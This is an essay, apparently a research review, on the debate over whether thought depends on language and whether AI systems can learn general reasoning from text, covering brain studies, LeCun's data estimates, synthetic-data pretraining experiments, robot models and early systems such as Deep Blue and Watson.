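The blogger rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, bases this objection on a close reading of Fedorenko and colleagues, who write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. A reflection must share some structure with whatever it reflects, and rollofthedice2 finds such structure in the researchers' evidence that languages are efficient codes. For the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between grammatically linked words add up to 13 in English word order, 15 in Japanese order, and 20 or 22 in two orders that languages rarely use. This is weak support, though, because short distances make a sentence easier to process whether it is profound or silly. The written proof is a better example of thought preserved in text.

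Riley also observes that a person without language can still reason and fall in love, whereas a language model without language is nothing. rollofthedice2 replies that a brain without neural activity is nothing either, which doesn't show what a working brain can do. Riley has a stronger example in riding a bicycle, a skill as hard to learn from text as playing the violin, Denning's example. rollofthedice2 answers that a reader can infer what riding involves from a detailed enough description, but nobody has learned to balance by reading. Still, this limit excludes very little of law, history or mathematics, where most of the knowledge is already written down.

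According to the summary in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, Riley's essay argues that people create knowledge when they become dissatisfied with the metaphors they have, and that a language model, which has no such dissatisfaction, will remain a "dead-metaphor machine", a phrase Landymore quotes. A year after the essay, Claude did much of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Riley could reply that a proof answers an old question within existing mathematics and doesn't give anyone a new way to see the world. But Riley expected a language model to be a repository of common sense, and the proof goes well beyond common sense.

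Fedorenko is more careful than Riley about what the brain evidence implies for machines. In Nautilus she says that early models such as GPT-2 were a good example of language without much ability to think. Larger models then improved at many cognitive tasks, but their developers had also trained them on huge amounts of computer code, added training objectives and used human feedback. She finds it hard to say which of these changes produced the improvement. For the same reason, Riley cannot treat current products as pure models of language.

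### What people lose without language

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that the human mind uses language for much more than communication. They examine what happens to people's thinking when they have less language than usual, and do not dispute the scans.

Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with hardly any language, because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. Lupyan et al. report that such children struggle with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people think. Fedorenko and colleagues discuss the same group and stress that they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal explanations, although some aspects of reasoning develop late. The two accounts differ mainly because Fedorenko and colleagues ask whether complex thought is possible without language, while Lupyan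 et al. ask how much language improves it. A child without language also misses most of what other people could have told them, so poor results may come from a lack of information rather than a lack of words to think with.

Numbers are a more specific case. People who have no number words find it hard to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts, probably because hardly anybody could invent a counting system alone, though almost anybody can learn one. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the symbol need not be a word. The numeral "9" represents the same quantity as "nine", and mathematical reasoning doesn't engage the language network. Their reply is convincing on this point, but it still implies that people need to learn some system of symbols from others before they can think exactly about nine things.

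The two papers cite findings on aphasia that seem to contradict each other but can both be true. Lupyan et al. cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on nonverbal reasoning tests and had trouble picking out a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Fedorenko and colleagues cite individuals who reason well despite severe aphasia. The brain areas for reasoning lie close to those for language, so a stroke often damages parts of both, which may explain a group's low average score. It is harder to explain how a patient who has lost language could still reason well if reasoning depended on language.

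But that patient learned to speak as a child and used language for decades before the injury. The case shows that an adult can keep thinking without language, but leaves open whether the same person would have learned to think as well without ever having had it. Lupyan et al. note that adults with aphasia mostly keep their understanding of other people's minds, while deaf children who grow up without sign language have trouble with it. One would expect this difference if language helps to build the ability but is no longer needed afterwards.

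Experiments with healthy adults avoid the problem of spreading brain damage. People get worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object when experimenters interfere with their use of language during the task. They also learn categories more easily when the categories have names. Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that all these effects come from the language network, because an interfering task may, for instance, take up attention.

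Language might shape an ability even if the adult brain exercises that ability outside its language areas. Lupyan et al. suggest that parts of language processing become specialised with practice, so we can learn little about how the abilities developed from separate areas in an adult brain. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the separation already exists by about the age of four. Neither side can yet examine the most important period, between six months and three years, when children begin to connect words with meanings, because children of that age are so difficult to scan. Fedorenko and colleagues list what happens in the brain during those years as an open question.

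Much of this dispute depends on distinctions that matter for a child but disappear in a training corpus. Text supplies words together with numerals, information together with a way of combining it, and language together with culture. Fedorenko attributes many supposed effects of language to culture, since people in a village where everyone navigates by the river will think and talk about space differently from people in Manhattan. A model trained on the villagers' writings would get their language and their culture together.

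### Language as compressed experience

Lupyan et al. attribute the power of language to its vocabulary. Every language has thousands of ready-made abstractions that earlier speakers found useful, and learning them is much easier than inventing them. On this account, a vocabulary is a compressed description of the world as it matters to people. They therefore extend Manning's point about prediction. A network, they say, can learn from text how things look and what causes what, as well as grammar and facts.

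In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) observes that the only AI systems able to reason across many domains are those trained extensively on language. Systems that recognise faces, drive cars or play Go can be superb, but only within their own domains. As an everyday example of reasoning across domains, Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model answered that the roll would probably move towards the low side and might fall off unless something stopped it. The answer assumes that the roll is lying on its side, but it combines facts about tables, gravity and friction that were not in the question.

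Rothschild's explanation is that language makes such inferences practical by reducing the computation they take. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" has 28 characters, or 224 bits at one byte each. (Rothschild gives 192, a small error.) Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million bits, over 50,000 times as many. The video also shows details the owner may not care about, such as the thief's jacket and the weather. A system predicting the next frame would have to account for these details, whereas the person who wrote the message has already left them out.

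Rothschild argues that a compact format may help people think even when they aren't communicating, because drawing conclusions gets harder as irrelevant detail accumulates. He is responding to a common argument against thinking in language. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he quotes, held that people compress their thoughts only because talking is slow, and that compression would serve no purpose inside a single head, where connections are fast. If Rothschild is right, the efficiency that Fedorenko and colleagues document in languages is compatible with a use in thought as well as communication.

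The claim about machines is based on which systems exist, and companies have put far more money into language models than into most alternatives. Rothschild denies that the pattern merely reflects priorities. He points out that companies have also worked hard on video games and still have no system that learns a new game as fast as a person does. He accepts that some results would prove him wrong, such as a system trained without any language that continues videos in ways showing a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's intentions. A note added in 2026 says that reasoning models support the argument. These models do write out their steps in words, but when the note was written there was no well-funded video-based rival of the same scale to compare them with.

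### Minds before words

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum accepts that language transforms thinking but believes that AI companies are building intelligence in the wrong order. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence begins with a model of the world, which an animal or a child uses to predict what its actions will do. Mice do this without language and with brains a thousand times smaller than ours. Infants do so before they speak, and this ability is part of what lets them learn to speak so quickly. Tenenbaum calls it "backward" to use a language model as the source of thinking and add everything else as a tool.

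LeCun also stresses what infants know but gives a different account of how they know it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that most six-month-olds have not yet grasped that unsupported objects fall, but that by ten months they have. In between, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another on the floor and watch. A helium balloon then fascinates the child because it breaks the rule. LeCun thinks babies learn this through observation and experiment, and that a machine could too with the right kind of training. Tenenbaum thinks the capacity to build models of the world is there from the start and doesn't simply emerge from predicting sensory data. If LeCun is right, engineers need better ways for machines to learn from video, whereas Tenenbaum's view implies that they need to build in some of the structure first.

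Tenenbaum's evidence against the language-first approach is mostly that the models it produces have uneven abilities. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination but got less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. In a study published in January 2025, models trained on images as well as text struggled to match people's judgements about whether a pictured stack of blocks would fall. Such gaps are evidence that the models' abilities are put together differently from a child's, but they are poor evidence of a permanent limit, since the letter-counting errors of 2023 proved temporary.

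In Tenenbaum's alternative, the language model only translates words into a form that a separate system can use for reasoning. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if somebody bumped the table. A language model translated each description into a short program, and a physics simulation ran the program several times with small variations. The averaged results predicted people's judgements almost as well as earlier simulations based on pictures had.

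This shows that language and thinking can be separate parts of one machine. But scientists had written at least part of the simulation code, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that nobody does this for a child. A newer prototype writes more of its own code. When asked about a canoe race in which one athlete has a stomach virus, it first works out in ordinary English how illness might affect strength, then adds this to its program. The general knowledge it uses for this step comes from a language model, which learned it from text. So although the prototype is designed to separate thinking from language, it still depends on text for most of its knowledge about the world.

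### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument compares amounts of data. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives one version. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain, and LeCun assumes that each carries 10 bytes a second.

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

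A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens, which LeCun counts as two bytes each.

10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

The child has therefore received about 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounds to 50. He concludes that text is too scarce and contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works.

The figures have since changed. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a July 2026 talk in which LeCun put all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. He said that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount of data.

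| | Earlier version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | about 10^14 bytes |
| A child's vision by age four | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | about 10^14 bytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1 |

Assuming the same waking hours, the later figure for vision implies a little under 1 byte a second for each fibre, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. The higher figure for text is reasonable, since two bytes per token was too low. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, or some 4.5 characters with the space, so the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 come to about 7 × 10^13 bytes. Revising two rough estimates lowers the ratio from 58 to 1, so it is weak support for the argument. With either set of estimates, a small child's eyes deliver at least as many bytes as the text used to train a large language model, which is still surprising.

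One objection is that most of those bytes are redundant. At the rate given earlier, a child who looks at the ceiling for one minute receives 1.2 gigabytes, as much as 400 copies of *War and Peace*, and learns almost nothing. LeCun's answer, as Le relays it, is that learning by prediction needs redundancy. This is a fair point, because a network can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. But it doesn't explain why a byte of video should teach as much as a byte of text. The example of the stolen bicycle suggests that video teaches far less per byte, at least about the things people usually want to know.

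Comparing words instead of bytes gives the opposite result. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Llama 3's training text contains roughly 11 trillion words, nearly 190,000 times as many. Children learn to converse fluently from far fewer words, so something else must make up the difference. LeCun would say it is the senses, and Tenenbaum would add the structure that infants are born with. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right. It also doesn't show that a machine has to learn the way a child does, because a machine can read the 11 trillion words.

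People born blind are a harder case for the argument, because they receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation yet grow up as intelligent as anyone else. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun responds by pointing to touch. Touch can teach a child that objects are solid and that they fall, but not that the sky is blue or that a glance is quicker than a stare. Blind people know these things too, and must learn much of this from what others say. So language can evidently give people some knowledge of a sense they have never had. But blind children can still hear, touch and move around, so their case doesn't show that language would be enough without any senses.

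### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun also argues, without counting bytes, that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can score every token in its finite list, but nobody can score every possible next frame of a video. Even an image of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, or about 10^3,010. Most of the detail in a real scene is also impossible to predict. Anyone who drops a bottle knows that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. A system trained to predict every dot therefore produces a blurry average.

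LeCun and Rothschild draw opposite conclusions from this fact. Rothschild argues that machines should reason in language because people have already removed the detail from it. LeCun wants machines to learn for themselves which detail to remove. The method, called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), trains two networks together. An encoder turns a scene into a compact description, and a predictor tries to forecast the next description instead of the next image. The designers have to prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. LeCun and Manyika compare this approach to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume while ignoring the position of every molecule.

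The eventual aim is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action:

next state = f(current state, action)

A machine with a good function f can simulate sequences of actions and pick one that leads to its goal, even in situations new to it. LeCun argues that a pure language model cannot plan this way. He acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, but he calls this a primitive form of search.

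By late 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was running a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding to pursue the idea. According to The Next Web, he said AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. This partly answers Rothschild, who had written that no network learned intuitive physics from video alone. Detecting such events is still far from reasoning about money, motives and medicine, as language models do.

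In September 2026, LeCun still held that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he told students at Sciences Po in Paris, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A month later, in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said that understanding language "turns out to be easy" compared with understanding the real world. His evidence was that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours.

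He also said that language models excel where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics. This concession makes his position compatible with the Riemann proof, but also narrower. If a system can do mathematics at that level and still lack human-like intelligence, then it mainly lacks the ability to see, move and handle things. That gap is serious for a household robot, but it matters much less for work that people do by reading and writing.

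### Two separate questions

On present evidence, adults can do most of their thinking without language. This doesn't settle whether a machine can learn to think from language, which depends on what text contains and how much of it training can extract. Riley treats an answer to the question about humans as an answer to the one about machines. Rothschild separates them, accepting that no tested form of thought requires language while holding that machines have learned to reason from it. Someone could also hold the reverse, that people think in words but a machine couldn't learn to think from text alone, because words work only because of a lifetime of seeing and touching what they refer to.

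Fedorenko writes in Nautilus that she, Andrea de Varda, Pengrui Han and Jacob Andreas found that the more capable language models seem to develop separate components for language and for different aspects of thought, much as the human brain does. These models learned largely from text and code. If they can develop that division, then finding it in an adult brain does not show whether the person learned to reason with or without the help of language.

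Lupyan et al. say that direct evidence about machines would require comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using versions of the tasks that need no words. They expect the networks without language to match the intelligence of animals and to struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's minds.

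## Training experiments with and without language

Lupyan et al. call for a comparison between two networks of the same design and size, trained with the same amount of computing power. The tasks without words could include continuing a pattern or predicting how a stack of blocks will fall. If the text-trained network did much better, something about language would be responsible.

### Why nobody has run the full comparison

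The most obvious obstacle is cost. The full test needs two pretraining runs, and Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that pretraining often takes tens of trillions of tokens. Their own experiments with models of 3 billion weights used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, or about 7 per cent of the text used to pretrain Llama 3, and they had no computing capacity left for more. A large company could afford the test, but half the money would go on a model that could not use language.

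A fair comparison is also hard to make. Nobody knows how many hours of video equal a trillion words, and such figures can vary widely, as the estimates of what a four-year-old has seen show. Internet video is full of speech, subtitles and street signs, so researchers would have to remove the language first. For the final tasks, they also have to add and train new input and output layers, because a text-trained network cannot take in pixels and a video-trained network cannot take in a written puzzle. The result then depends partly on this extra training.

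Researchers have instead run smaller tests that change one factor at a time. If a text-trained network does well on a task without words, the cause may be language itself. But any data with enough structure might work as well as text, the transformer might suit many tasks whatever it has trained on, or the network might do well because it is large. Comparing the network with an untrained transformer shows how much the design contributes, and comparing it with a transformer trained on artificial patterns separates the effect of language from that of structure. Scale is the hardest to test this way, because most of these experiments use networks hundreds or thousands of times smaller than leading models.

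### From text to images, proteins and movement

An early test measured how much of a text-trained network could be used unchanged on other kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all of the 124 million weights in OpenAI's GPT-2, so that further training could not change them. To sort small photographs into ten classes, they trained only about 107,000 weights, or 0.086 per cent. The attention layers, which pass information between parts of a picture, stayed exactly as they were after training on text.

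They compared this network with frozen transformers that had been trained on other data or not trained at all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven tasks. In nested arithmetic, the network had to evaluate expressions such as max(4, 3, min(2, 3), 1, 0). In the protein task, it had to assign each protein to one of 1,195 possible folds.

| What the frozen network had learned | Recalling bits | Nested arithmetic | Photographs | Protein folds |
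|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 75.8 | 34.3 | 61.7 | 9.3 |
| Recalling bits | 100 | 35.4 | 62.6 | 7.8 |
| Classifying images | 100 | 37.4 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Predicting text | 100 | 38.4 | 68.2 | 12.7 |

Training on text first worked best for proteins, and training on images first worked best for photographs. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both are made of discrete units with a kind of grammar. But much of the success came from the transformer itself. They also tried a frozen LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, with random weights and some additions to match the transformer. It scored 16.7 per cent on nested arithmetic. A transformer with random weights scored 17.6 points higher than the LSTM, and the text-trained network scored 21.7 points higher.

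Even the last four points depended little on anything specific to English. When the researchers gave a transformer random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's, it scored 37.4 per cent on nested arithmetic, only one point below GPT-2. The same method made results on photographs worse, so the exact weights did matter there. Larger networks also did better, with or without training on text. Between the smallest and largest networks, accuracy on photographs rose by 3.9 points for the text-trained ones and by 4.0 points for the random ones.

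The main result, that the frozen network did about as well as a transformer trained from scratch for each task, did not hold up. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu's group had used one rate for nearly every task, and it was too high for networks whose weights could all change. With a suitable rate, a transformer trained from scratch classified 77.8 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 66.3 per cent for the frozen GPT-2.

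Rothermel and colleagues also let all of GPT-2's weights change. It then scored 77.7 per cent, so pretraining on text had brought no benefit. On a harder version of the task, in which the network receives a greyscale picture one pixel at a time, GPT-2 scored 67.8 per cent and the network trained from scratch scored 62.0 per cent. Pretraining on text can evidently help with a task that has nothing to do with text. But the study included no network pretrained on other data, so the benefit may not be due to language.

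A year later, language seemed to have a much clearer advantage in the control of movement. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained transformers to move simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper, from recordings of earlier attempts. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and an expert 100, a transformer without pretraining averaged 74.7. One of the same size pretrained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3, and GPT-2 averaged 80.1. Training was also faster after pretraining on Wikipedia, taking 43 minutes instead of 3 hours 14 minutes for a walking body. A network similar to GPT-2 but trained to predict pixels instead of words scored only 3.7.

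The last figure is weaker evidence for language than it looks, even though the two networks had trained on about the same number of tokens. Reid and colleagues report that the pixel network never converged, meaning its training on the new task did not settle on a solution. Its score of 3.7 therefore reflects a failed training run more than how much a network can learn from images.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) then removed most of the case for pretraining on Wikipedia. It replaced the encyclopedia with strings of 100 meaningless symbols. A fixed table of random probabilities determined each symbol based only on the one before it, a process called a Markov chain. Over 12 sets of recordings, with 20 runs on each, the average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after pretraining on Wikipedia and 73.6 after pretraining on the symbols. Pretraining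 on the symbols also took only a quarter as many updates.

Chains in which the next symbol depended on the last five did slightly worse, at 71.8. Symbols drawn independently at random did at least as well as Wikipedia. In these results, neither language nor rich structure gave an advantage. A likely explanation is that almost any brief training puts the weights into a range from which they learn faster, much as the averages and spreads of GPT-2's weights did in nested arithmetic.

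### Artificial patterns in place of text

If structure matters more than language, a network should be able to learn something useful from patterns that no person wrote. Cellular automata are a convenient source of such patterns. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some rules soon make the whole row uniform, some produce a short repeating cycle, and some produce patterns that look random. A few, such as Rule 110, produce intricate structures that move and collide.

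Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained a separate GPT-2-style network on each of many rules. They then froze the networks and trained only new input and output layers, either to solve puzzles with changing shapes or to predict moves in games between strong chess players. Networks trained on complex rules learned to solve the puzzles in fewer rounds of training, and predicted chess moves more accurately, than networks trained on uniform or repetitive rules. Some of the most chaotic rules were poor preparation, presumably because they left too little to predict.

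The researchers conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Their experiment is good evidence for a weaker claim, that networks learn more from complex data than from simple data, even when no intelligent being produced the data. They compared their networks with one that had random weights but not with one trained on text, so in effect they ran only the half of Lupyan's test that leaves language out.

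Other researchers use artificial patterns as a short warm-up before text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets. In one version the brackets nest, as in ([{}]), much as one clause sits inside another. In a second version they may cross, as in ([{])}, but every opening bracket still has a partner. The saving from a warm-up counts the bracket training as a cost:

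saving = 1 − (warm-up steps + text steps) ÷ text steps needed without a warm-up

If a network needs 10,000 steps of text to reach some level of loss, but only 6,000 after 500 steps of brackets, the saving is 1 − 6,500 ÷ 10,000, or 35 per cent. For an actual model with a billion weights, training first on crossing brackets saved 33 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, Hu and colleagues found that brackets were a better warm-up than the same amount of extra text, and that random strings were worse than no warm-up at all. Random symbols had been good enough for the simulated hopper, so the choice of warm-up evidently matters more for learning language than for learning to hop.

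Hu's group chose brackets partly because they are close to grammar. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used data that look nothing like sentences. Each sequence shows a 12-by-12 grid of cells changing over time, with ten possible states per cell. A small network with random weights determines how the grid changes. Each sequence has a new rule, so the model can predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones. After 164 million tokens of this data, training continued on ordinary text.

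The warm-up lowered the final perplexity of a model with 3 billion weights by about 6 per cent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. The model also matched one trained without the warm-up while using up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of moving grids worked better than one on 1.6 billion tokens of good text. The share of school mathematics problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose only slightly, from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

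Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do nearly all pretraining on such data, with a little text to supply meaning. Their comparison doesn't yet show that this would work. Every model went on to train on billions of tokens of text, so the warm-up on text added more of the same kind of data, while the warm-up on grids added practice at something different. The result shows that grids are a good supplement to text, but not that they could replace it.

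By September 2026, Yamaguchi and colleagues had run the largest test of the method, with models of up to 7 billion weights and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Hu's crossing brackets still helped. At 3 billion weights, they raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 49.4 to 50.7, and in a longer run they reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens while taking about 1 per cent of the computation. At 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text did almost nothing, so the benefit came from the brackets, not the additional steps.

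The same study tested Hu's explanation that training on brackets teaches a model something about grammar. The bracket warm-up stably improved models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training text. It improved their ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text in all 12, and stably in seven. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the brackets teach a model to find a particular place earlier in a sequence. A warm-up on cellular automata also requires this, and it helped almost as much. A warm-up on deleting repeated symbols from a list, which only requires a record of which symbols have appeared, lowered the average score by 7.2 points.

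So not all richly structured data works as a warm-up. A warm-up helps if it trains the attention layers to use earlier parts of the sequence, and Lee's group had independently found that those layers account for most of the benefit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) points to similar gains in vision and suggests that such mechanisms may not be specific to one kind of data.

However, the warm-up did not compensate for missing text. When Yamaguchi's group removed web pages from the main training and left only code and mathematics, the gain from brackets fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Together, the experiments show that a language model can learn some basic skills from sources other than language. But artificial patterns contain nothing about medicine, law or where people keep their cups, and none of the experiments found another source for that knowledge.

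### Robots with and without a language-trained base

Robots are a harder test of transfer, because language can describe the physical world but cannot move anything in it. Many current robot systems start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web and can answer questions about pictures. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed how such a model could control a robot arm directly. They wrote each action as eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One number indicates whether to stop, six give the hand's movement and rotation, and the last sets the gripper. The model learned to produce these numbers the same way it produces words.

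The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. On tasks in these data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a transformer with 35 million weights that learned from the same recordings. RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on commands that needed outside knowledge, such as moving a can to the person with glasses.

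RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, with up to 55 billion weights, so these figures alone don't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The researchers therefore trained a version with 5 billion weights from scratch, on the robot data only, and it did very poorly. A large transformer is thus not enough when robot data are scarce, and pretraining on the web made the difference. This experiment can't show whether the words or the pictures mattered more, because the version trained from scratch lacked both.

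RT-2 could obey "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" and "move X near the sum of two plus one", although the robot data contained neither Spanish instructions of this kind nor sums, and nobody can learn either from unlabelled pictures. But Brohan and colleagues say that the web data gave the robot no new motions. It could use a familiar grasp on a new object for a new reason, but could not learn a new grasp by reading about one. This limit resembles the one in the argument about learning to ride a bicycle from a description.

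A more careful comparison, *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attached the same small action module to nine vision-language models and tested them in three simulated environments. As with RT-2, performance collapsed without any pretraining, here in two of the environments. Among the pretrained models, a better language model did not reliably control the robot better. In one environment the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, succeeded in 60.4 per cent of trials and the largest, with 31 billion, in 44.8 per cent. Model size therefore does not explain these differences well, at least within this range.

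The researchers also froze parts of each model while training it to control the robot. In one environment, the score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five.

| Model | All weights trained | Vision part frozen | Word representations frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 3.87 |
| Paligemma-1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 3.49 |

*VLM4VLA* concludes that vision is the bottleneck and that the language part is less critical. The figures support the first claim but not the second. Freezing a component shows whether it needs more training, and a component that already works well may not need any. The experiment also froze only one piece of the language part, the table that turns words into numbers, while the main layers kept training. Measuring how much language contributes would require starting from a model of the same size that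 had learned from pictures alone.

*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the original pretraining is a key source of a robot's performance. Training that added small adjustments to the pretrained weights gave a more reliable starting point than training that rewrote all of them, which suggests that heavy rewriting destroys something useful. This again supports pretraining on words and images together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

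### Video models as a rival source of general ability

If language is special, a model that learns from video should remain a specialist. The strongest challenge to this prediction is a Google DeepMind study by Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), who tested the video generator Veo 3 on visual tasks for which it had no specific training. Given a starting picture and a written instruction, Veo 3 produced a video of the task being carried out. It could pick out objects, find edges, edit images, imitate the use of tools and solve simple mazes. Like GPT-3, Veo 3 is a single model that was trained to generate one kind of data but could do many tasks on request.

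In terms of breadth, this is a real problem for the view that only language produces general systems. It favours the broader explanation that a large model learns many skills if it has to generate rich and varied data. But Veo 3 takes its instructions in words, so it isn't the language-free system that Rothschild said could prove him wrong. The tasks are also mostly visual, whereas a language model can work on contracts, diagnoses and computer programs.

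Meta's V-JEPA 2, published in June 2025, comes closer to training without language. It uses the method LeCun favours, and learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting compact representations of hidden parts of each clip. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, reports that this video encoder, trained without language, did better than text-trained models on tasks that depend on fine details of timing and physical motion. Language is therefore not necessary for learning how things move, and video can work better than text. But V-JEPA 2 answers questions about a video only when researchers connect it to a language model, so its success is in perception and prediction more than in general reasoning.

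Robotics may provide the most direct comparison of the two approaches. *EgoStudy* (2026) describes a growing family of robot models that learn from how a scene changes during an action, and compares one of them with a model built on a vision-language base. *GroundingPI* (2026) sets out a stricter comparison. It replaces both systems' control modules with the same one and blocks every route by which an instruction could reach that module without passing through the base model. Any remaining difference in performance should then come from what the base models learned.

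Even in this design, both robots get their instructions in words. The experiment can show whether video generation or image-and-text training better prepares a robot to handle objects, but a better result for video generation would not show that a robot can do without language. To test that, researchers would need a video model trained without captions or speech, and would have to show the robot its goal, perhaps as a picture of the finished task.

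## How far each milestone's methods carried over to other tasks

Small experiments can separate the effect of language from other causes, but they cannot show what happens at the largest scale. The landmark systems can, although nobody designed them as a comparison. How many tasks a finished system can handle is a separate question from how many its training method can be used for. The method that trained AlphaZero to play chess also works for Go, for example, but the resulting chess network is useless at Go. A finished system that can take on new tasks is more useful to its users, because nobody has to repeat the work of building it.

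### Deep Blue and Watson

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then scored the position at the end of each line. It worked back from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side would pick its best option. Programs of this kind can skip most lines. Suppose one move guarantees a score of at least +1, and the program then finds that a second move allows a reply leading to −2. It can drop the second move without examining any other replies, because the opponent can already hold it to −2.

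The scoring rule came from people. A typical chess program adds up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁ × material + w₂ × king safety + w₃ × pawn structure + …

*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) reports that Deep Blue's judgements came from numerous grandmasters. The rest of its playing strength came from speed. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov examined 2.

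Searching ahead through possible moves works in any two-player game with known rules, and programmers used it for draughts and shogi too. But a chess program's weight for king safety is no help in Go, which has no king. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) observes that adapting programs tuned to one game to other problems takes a lot of human effort. Deep Blue had learned nothing that another program could reuse, and its search technique was decades old when it won.

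Watson's feat was almost as narrow, even though it involved language. It won its *Jeopardy!* match with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for the two champions. For each clue, Watson searched a stored library for possible answers. More than a hundred scoring programs then rated each candidate, for example on whether it was the right type of thing or fitted the dates in the clue. Watson used learned weights to combine the ratings into one confidence figure, and buzzed only if it was high enough.

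Every part of Watson served the single task of naming whatever a clue describes. To adapt it to medicine, IBM's engineers had to supply medical texts, retrain the weights on medical questions and add new components. Watson took English as input but could not translate a clue or turn it into a poem, so the ability to process English does not by itself give a system breadth.

### AlexNet and features that other tasks could reuse

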